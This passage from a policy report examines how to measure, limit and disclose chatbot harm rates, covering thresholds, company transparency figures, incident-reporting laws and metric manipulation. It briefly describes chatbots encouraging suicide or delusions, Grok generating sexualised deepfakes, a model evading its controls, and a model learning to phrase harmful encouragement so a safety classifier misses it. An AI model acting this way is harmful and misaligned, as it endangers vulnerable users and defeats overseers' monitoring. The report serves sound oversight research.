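Benefits are also easier to assert than to measure. OpenAI reported how often its replies met its own standards but gave no estimate of suicides prevented. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to quantify. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends that risk managers consider benefits once they understand the potential harms. That order seems right, since otherwise a company could weigh vague hopes of benefit against a known danger.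 Even when benefits outweigh harms, a company should remove any harm it can without losing the benefits, so it should adopt a safeguard that would prevent the 50 cases without losing the 200.

A regulator can combine rules. For chatbots, the most convincing combination is a maximum rate for the most exposed users and HSE's duty to adopt any safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. That duty gets stricter as more people use the product, because the same safeguard prevents more deaths. A yearly total could also trigger an investigation.

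### Severity

So far the only harm has been death. Real counts mix deaths with rude answers, bad advice and lost files, and a plain total says almost nothing about the rare, serious ones. One remedy is to give each kind of harm a weight and add up the results. Here are two invented years:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude answers | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −50% |
| Deaths | 10 | 15 | +50% |
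| Plain total | 2,000,010 | 1,000,015 | −50% |
| Total if a death counts as 100,000 rude answers | 3,000,000 | 2,500,000 | −17% |
| Total if a death counts as 1,000,000 rude answers | 12,000,000 | 16,000,000 | +33% |

The product got safer only if a death is less bad than 200,000 rude answers, and no measurement can settle whether it is. HSE says there are no generally agreed weights even for comparing deaths, such as a child's with an old person's, or one from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause.

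Aviation avoids the trade-off by setting a separate limit for each class of failure.

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

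Because each class of failure has its own limit, an aircraft manufacturer can't offset an extra crash by making flights smoother. Someone still had to decide that each class should be a hundred times rarer than the one before, but that decision is public, and readers can see which limit a product has broken. Separate limits would suit chatbots for the same reason.

Deciding how low a rate is low enough is difficult for psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues tested a framework for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response, using a five-level severity scale. When they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither psychological harm from chatbots nor a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add these scores up. At the peak, Grok was producing around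 6,700 of the deepfakes an hour. A separate limit for each kind of harm would need to account for volume, since a moderate harm to a million people may be worse than a severe harm to one.

#### Children

An overall average can hide the danger to children, just as it can for heavy users. Suppose a chatbot has 780 million adult users, of whom 700 die because of it in a year, and 20 million teenage users, of whom 100 die. The overall rate is one death per million users, but the rate is about 0.9 for adults and 5 for teenagers. A company that only had to meet the overall limit would pass, and it could still pass if the teenage rate rose, as long as the adult rate fell slightly.

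Near chemical plants, HSE applies different criteria to housing than to schools, hospitals and old people's homes. British rules also ban under-18s from some work with lead. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced a licensing scheme for adventure centres, although the historical death rate was low. HSE attributes this to society expecting a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people.

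Gomez and colleagues propose raising an incident's severity score when its victims are especially vulnerable. They point out that AI companies already try to predict users' ages but don't use the predictions when judging how severe an incident was. A separate limit for children would be simpler and harder to dispute. Most companies would have too few deaths among teenagers to calculate a reliable yearly rate, so the limit would have to apply to something more common, such as the share of teenagers' conversations about suicide in which the model responds badly.

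### Proposals for AI

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) describes the alternative, a risk threshold. One such threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use.

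Companies have been reluctant to put numbers on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term. The assessment argues that the company must already be using some tolerance, and asks it to publish a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

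Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has put the extinction risk that humanity would accept at about 1 in 100 million per year. He gave this figure in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, where he also said that nothing from the heads of AI companies suggests the real risk is anywhere near that low. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell has also urged governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

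With 8 billion people alive, Russell's figure is equivalent to an average of 80 deaths a year, so it isn't excessively strict. But it is hard to show that a system meets it. By the rule of three, that would take a clean record of 300 million years. Aircraft makers can't wait for a billion flight hours either, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model.

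Experts are lukewarm about numerical thresholds. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
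| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Respondents from companies slightly disagreed that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents agreed (0.70). One respondent to a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." Respondents also tended to doubt that limits from other industries apply to AI. However, CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* notes that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries.

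The objection about probabilities is strong for extinction or a pandemic but much weaker for everyday harms. A company can sample real conversations to estimate how often its model responds badly to suicidal users, so a regulator could limit that rate now. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% pass mark for especially severe harms is already such a limit, though it applies to test prompts rather than real conversations.

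Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for changes instead. Psychological harm from chatbots happens all the time, so a rule triggered by any harm would always be in effect. Banks have the same problem with fraud, and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would similarly have to report a sudden jump in a harm's prevalence, a sustained increase, or a rise past a fixed level. Companies would need to measure continuously and agree on what to measure, or each would set its own baseline. The fixed level seems indispensable, because a high but steady rate would never meet the other two conditions. A bank usually bears much of the loss from the fraud it tolerates, whereas the harm an AI company tolerates falls mainly on its users.

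## What companies disclose and what the law asks for

Outsiders can hold an AI company to a maximum harm rate only if they can see the rate or the figures needed to calculate it. As of late 2026, the main companies regularly publish counts of the abuse they report and the accounts they ban, but they seldom publish the total amount of use those counts came from.

Many of the counts concern child safety. US law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic (2026) give each company's total for the first half of the year. Google doesn't separate AI-related reports from the rest, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (Varner, 2025). Meta's platforms sent more than half of the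 reports NCMEC received in 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists xAI among 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place, though it notes that xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

| Company | Figure | Period | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126,597 child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | None |
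| Anthropic | 15,079 child-safety reports | January–June 2026 | None |
| Anthropic | 11.4 million banned accounts | January–June 2026 | None |
| Meta | Nearly 11 million child-safety reports | 2025 | None |
| Meta | Share of views that break a rule | Quarterly | Views of posts, not chatbot conversations |
| Google | YouTube's violative view rate | Quarterly | Video views, not chatbot conversations |
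| xAI | Over half of child-safety reports lacked a location | 2025 | xAI's own reports, not use |

OpenAI's 126,597 reports are 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the first half of 2025. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. That gives 107 reports per million weekly users in the first period and 141 in the second, a rise of 31%. But the July figure came just after the first period ended, and ChatGPT was growing fast. If it averaged 500 million weekly users over those six months, the rate fell from 150 per million to 141. OpenAI could show whether the rate rose or fell by publishing ChatGPT's average weekly users for each half-year.

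The numerator counts reports. OpenAI explains that it may send several about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the total does not show how many offenders, images or children were involved.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, which may be more informative. The first edition will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but hasn't listed any metrics. It has not committed to publishing account bans, referrals by country, or the error rate of its system for guessing users' ages. If the report gives the number of police referrals for the half-year without a usage figure, readers will be no more able to calculate a referral rate than they were with the 200 referrals for the third quarter.

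### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic has published its number of bans for four six-month periods. The figure of 1.45 million below comes from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that quotes the company's page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
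| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last six months. Claude may have gained many users, more of them may have misused it, or Anthropic may have become quicker to ban. The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. For early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, but its later pages add breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. Somebody banned for signing up from an unsupported country hasn't necessarily harmed anyone.

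The appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, as one would expect if a new detector were raising more false alarms. This is weak evidence, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026, and people who think they were wrongly banned are presumably more likely to appeal. The published figures can't show what share of the other 96.5% were rightly banned.

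Anthropic's child-safety figures have a different problem, which is that the unit changed. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, but for the first half of 2026 it gave the number of reports it sent, which was 15,079. One report can contain several pieces of content, so readers can't compare the last figure with the earlier two. Anthropic did split the new total by method of detection, which is useful. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 reports. A classifier for new images produced 2,018, and another 193 were for grooming, trafficking and similar offences, which leaves 254 unexplained. If Anthropic improves the classifier next year, readers will still be able to compare the hash matches alone.

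### How AI-related child-abuse reports reached 1.5 million

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* records 4,700 CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The more than twentyfold increase from 2024 to 2025 came mostly from one company's scans of data that no user had sent to a model.

The increase first became public in the middle of 2025. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) put AI-related reports at 440,419 for the first half of the year, up from 6,835 a year earlier. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, describes how people interpreted such figures. The New York Times had reported 485,000 for the same months, including 380,000 from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill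 then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

In January 2026 Bloomberg journalists found that Amazon had been scanning images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, and reporting to NCMEC whatever the scanner flagged (the story also ran in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon said that none of the material was AI-generated. The confusion arose partly because NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick both for abuse images in training data and for images a model has made.

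Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 of its training-data reports for 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives, which Amazon retracted. The scanner may still have been right about nearly every item it examined. Amazon scanned billions of items, and if the total was 2 billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about 1 harmless item in 1,800, which is a specificity of about 99.95% with a precision of 0.4%. Amazon had chosen a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. That is reasonable for cleaning training data, but it makes the number of reports useless as a count of abuse material if nobody reviews the flags.

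NCMEC has since divided the AI-related reports for 2025 by type:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and a text prompt to try to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
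| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material. The later breakdown supports this for the 7,000 reports in the third row, but another 175,000 describe people using AI tools on abuse files or trying to generate such material. Amazon's reports also do not account for the whole increase. Its AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024. Even if all of those counted as AI-related, reports from other senders rose from about 36,000 to well over 300,000.

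OpenAI sent some of these, and its total for the first half of 2025 was about 80 times that of a year before. Varner reports that the company attributed the increase to more capacity for reviewing cases, more products that accept images, and growth in users. More review capacity raises the reporting probability, while more image products and more users raise exposure. All three could be true even if no given user had become more likely to commit an offence. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new tool for detecting abuse material, described in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Wide use of the tool could raise the count again.

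The same form can also produce an undercount. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000.

Changes in the law also affect these counts. In 2024 the REPORT Act required American companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC considers the higher trafficking count a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously had no duty to report. In Europe, by contrast, privacy rules stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material in December 2020, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. That exemption expired on April 3, 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*,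 so a fall in European reports this year would be poor evidence that abuse had declined.

### Legal duties to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to describe individual events to a regulator. None of the four sets of rules below requires them to report a figure for exposure.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | National authorities |
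| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
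| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, on similar lines | 72 hours | The state |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, according to Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The national authority then has seven days to act, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

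These duties were to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act. According to National Law Review, they now start on December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

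Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, though the same delay probably applies. This monitoring could produce actual rates, because companies must collect data on how their systems perform in use. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models accept a similar duty under its Measure 3.5. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies how to analyse the data. Two companies could comply while one counted harms per user and the other per message.

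Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and matters more for chatbots, because it covers the most powerful general-purpose models whatever people use them for. The Code gives its signatories 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, covers only high-risk systems, not these models (European Commission, 2025).

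**California and New York.** California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to give the number of people who used the model. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the public can't request them because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to a handful of developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

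Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversation in which a chatbot encouraged him. Article 55 would require the company to report the death if the model had directly or indirectly led to it. SB 53 probably wouldn't, because one suicide is far below its threshold for a catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model. If 100 people died this way in separate incidents, California might receive no reports. The EU might receive 100 and still be unable to tell whether the model was more dangerous than its rivals, because companies wouldn't have to report how many people had similar conversations.

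The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, comes closer to requiring a rate. It requires platforms to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports under it. However, Anthropic applies the law only to certain features of Claude.ai, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) deals partly with blocking web addresses in search results. Extending these two requirements to ordinary conversations would help more than adding another duty to describe individual incidents.

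### What other industries have learned about reporting

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They found that a single system can seldom be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear a fine don't report their mistakes. American aviation therefore has a separate system for voluntary reports. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes the reporter's identity. The aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

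Copying it doesn't always work. The railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Voluntary reports, like spontaneous reports about medicines, can't provide a reliable rate. They would be more useful for finding out how failures happen, while compulsory figures would show how often they happen.

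Vague rules allow companies to avoid reporting. When American car makers' duty to disclose safety defects was unclear, some denied that a defect was a safety matter, and one of them later recalled its cars for the same defect. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The term "critical safety incident" is similarly open to interpretation. For example, a company might decide that a model that evaded its controls for an hour was not out of control.

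Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harm. Because near misses are so much more common, trends in them become visible much sooner. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 4 deaths and 1,200 near misses in one year, and to 6 deaths and 1,800 near misses in the next. Chance could easily explain two more deaths but not 600 more near misses. The comparison still has to account for how much the chatbot was used each year and whether the company became more willing to report near misses. The AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, so regulators will be working with the smaller counts.

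Wei and Heim also found that people tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. California's law lets members of the public report critical incidents directly to the state, but if chatbot users behave like these consumers, the company will hear about most harms first. A regulator could ask the company how many complaints of each type it receives, in addition to the few incidents that meet the legal threshold.

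Fear of being sued also discourages reporting. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. Some firms keep fewer records because of the same fear, and a legal duty to report can't recover information they never recorded.

### The call for regular figures

In an October 2025 New York Times article, Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, called for regular, comparable figures. The article appeared the day after OpenAI published its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. OpenAI did not include earlier estimates for comparison, either then or in its update four months later, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing.

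Adler had also warned, in a post quoted by Raicu, that companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. OpenAI announced the fall in bad replies but not the rate, which is consistent with this. A fixed schedule would make such selection harder, because companies would have to publish in bad quarters as well as good ones.

Privacy is one of three main reasons companies are cautious. Someone has to read sensitive conversations to check a classifier, and a figure for a small group, such as suicidal teenagers in one small country, might help identify people. Privacy is a good reason to leave out very small groups and limit who reads the conversations, but not to withhold a national or global rate, which can't identify anyone.

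Another is that methods change, as OpenAI warned when it published its estimates. A new classifier could easily double the measured rate. But a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same month's conversations and publish both results. If the old one gives 0.10% and the new one 0.20%, readers know that the change of classifier doubled the measured rate.

The strongest reason is that disclosure can make a company look worse. Amazon reported far more suspected abuse material than its rivals, and for six months people took this as a sign that its models were unusually prone to generating it. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon was trying to protect its models, although she also criticises it for flooding NCMEC with reports that nobody could act on. OpenAI's disclosure of its own prevalence figures also counted against it, because an entry about them inflated the 2025 harm count that Mengesha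 and colleagues drew from the AI Incident Database.

Making every large company publish the same figures would remove most of this penalty, but a plaintiff could still use a high published rate to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous. Lawmakers could bar the figures from use in court, as doctors would like for their reports, but victims would then lose evidence that might be central to a fair claim. It might be better to protect voluntary reports of near misses but not the compulsory rates.

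### Lowering the rate without reducing harm

Once a published rate affects a company's reputation or legal position, the company has an incentive to lower it in whatever way is easiest. Suppose, ignoring false alarms, that 10,000 out of 1 billion conversations are harmful and the company's classifier finds 90% of the harmful ones.

| What the company does | Harms counted | Conversations | Published rate per million |
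|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,000 | 1 billion | 9.0 |
| Counts only the most explicit 60% of harms | 5,400 | 1 billion | 5.4 |
| Uses a classifier that finds 60% instead of 90% | 6,000 | 1 billion | 6.0 |
| Adds 500 million trivial conversations to the denominator | 9,000 | 1.5 billion | 6.0 |
| All three | 3,600 | 1.5 billion | 2.4 |

The published rate falls by 73% although the same 10,000 conversations are harmful in every row. The company needn't intend to deceive anyone. A lawyer might narrow the definition to make it clearer, an engineer might raise the classifier's threshold to spare reviewers false alarms, and the extra conversations might come from a new search engine feature that writes short summaries. OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on violence could have a similar effect. If ChatGPT ends a user's chat three times and the user starts again each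 time, one long conversation becomes four short ones, which adds three to the denominator.

A harder case is a company that trains its model to avoid whatever its classifier flags. The model might learn to stop encouraging delusions, or it might learn to encourage them in words that the classifier misses. The published rate would fall either way, with no change to the definition, the classifier or the denominator. Only people who read a fresh sample of conversations, including unflagged ones, could tell which had happened.

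### What a checkable disclosure needs

A disclosure that outsiders could check would include the following:

1. A written definition of the harmful event, with borderline examples. Without it, readers can't tell a safer model from a narrower definition.
2. The numerator and the denominator as separate numbers. Readers can then see which of them moved, and work out how many people or conversations are involved.
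3. Totals for users, conversations and messages over the same period. A company that publishes only one can choose the unit that flatters it.
4. A list of the products and types of traffic included. Otherwise automated requests or a popular new feature can dilute the rate unnoticed.
5. How the company drew its sample, and what it left out. Temporary chats, business accounts and children may all have different rates from the rest.
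6. The classifier's sensitivity, specificity and precision, with the number of human labels behind them and how often the labellers agreed. A flagged share can be many times too high or too low without these.
7. A range that allows for errors in the classifier as well as chance in the sample. A range for chance alone can look very precise around a wrong number.
8. Both the prevalence of risky conversations and the conditional failure rate, measured on ordinary traffic. The first mostly reflects who uses the product, and the second how well the model treats them.
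9. Separate rates for children, heavy users and the riskiest topics, in categories fixed before the company sees the results. An average can hide a dangerous rate in a small group.
10. A dated record of every change in method, with old and new results for the same period. A break in the series would otherwise look like a change in safety.
11. Publication on fixed dates, so that the company can't skip a bad half-year.
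12. An outside check of the figures by someone with access to the underlying data. The other items are only as reliable as the company that supplies them.

OpenAI and Anthropic could provide the second and third items almost immediately, since they already count their users and conversations. The sixth takes more work because people have to read and label many conversations for every rare harm.

An outside auditor could check a company's harm rate without seeing every user's chats. The auditor could mix 200 conversations that experts agree are harmful into the company's sample without telling the staff which ones. If the classifier flagged 150, its sensitivity would be about 75%, with a 95% range of roughly 69–81%. The planted conversations would have to resemble real ones in length and subtlety, because a classifier may catch only the obvious cases. The auditor could also recount the denominator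 from the server logs, which would show whether the company had inflated it, without reading users' messages.
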